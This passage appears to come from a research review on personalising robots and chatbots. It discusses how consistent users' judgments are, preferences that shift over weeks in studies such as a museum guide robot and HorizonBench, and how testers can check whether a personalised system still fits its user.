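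Anyone who fine-tunes a policy for one user should therefore run the two tests for each factor and also test the policy on a set of ordinary requests before and after fine-tuning. A system that freezes the shared network and learns only personal weights is less exposed to this problem, because personalisation doesn't change its general skills.

### People's own preferences

The benchmark uses only simulated robots and preset preferences that can be expressed in words and measured by software. Fifteen people gave the preferences an average of 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility in a real home, but nobody tested whether a robot could satisfy those people's own wishes. The satisfaction score also covers only part of the two-sided test, since it doesn't measure whether behaviour stays the same when a nuisance factor changes.

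Studies with real participants often assign the preferences as well. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 people worked with a chatbot over three sessions but adopted a given set of preferences. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants saw the movement they were supposed to teach the robot. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a robot's wiping or folding was from the requested style, which is more informative than task success, but a language model wrote the requests. In the real-world trials of *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a member of the research team played the user.

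People's judgments are a less reliable standard when they are based on personal taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked. One answer in each pair drew on personal memories and the other didn't. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of cases where they had originally called one answer much better.

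This limits how well any model can score. Suppose that each answer independently matches the person's lasting preference with probability q. Two answers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.74 when q is about 0.85. Even a model that knew everyone's lasting preferences would match only about 85% of their strong choices. The researchers' own reward model matched 72.8%, which is better than it looks against a maximum of 100%. The estimate of 85% is rough, since it rests on 46 comparisons.

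The 60-trial rule therefore works when a tester can check each trial against a requirement the user has confirmed, such as "the mug must be blue", but not when each trial needs a fresh opinion from the user. Leaving out questions on which people have no settled view also makes sense. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical chatbot answers. In 57% of them, the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference, as with a reply to "Hello".

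A few studies track people's own preferences as they use a system. In Silver and colleagues' online study of robot feeding, predictions of each person's choice of dip, ready signal and spoken messages became more accurate over successive meals. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested a feeding robot in the homes of two people with limited mobility, who were also co-authors. Over five days they ate six meals with it, some alone, some in front of the television and some with other people, and adjusted it as they went. When eating with someone else, one of them wanted the arm to move back after each bite so that they could see the other person better. In interviews for the project, people also said their preferences would vary with their energy during the day and with their medical condition over time.

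Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, observed such changes directly. Six blind people walked through a museum with a guide robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could ask for help themselves or have the robot do it. These are the shares of requests that four of them left to the robot:

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
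| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A profile based on the first week would have suited P4 but been wrong for P5 in later weeks. P1 is harder to interpret. He preferred to speak for himself but used the robot in noisy or crowded places, so his preference may have stayed the same while conditions in the museum changed. The data is also limited, since P1 responded to only about eight alerts in the third week. A tester would have to repeat the same situation in different weeks to tell whether his preference or the conditions had changed.

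*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of such changes. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 of their everyday preferences in seven surveys. They also named a planned experience and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement is probably noise, since people often change their answers when nothing has happened. But if even half of it is real, a robot that passed all of its tests could be ignoring the wrong things a few months later.

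The same researchers used these figures to simulate 360 users whose preferences changed after events they mentioned in conversation. The best of 25 language models picked the answer that matched the user's current preference 52.8% of the time, and all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. After a user mentions a new job or a new baby, a system should therefore check whether an old preference still holds, then repeat the tests for the factors that changed.
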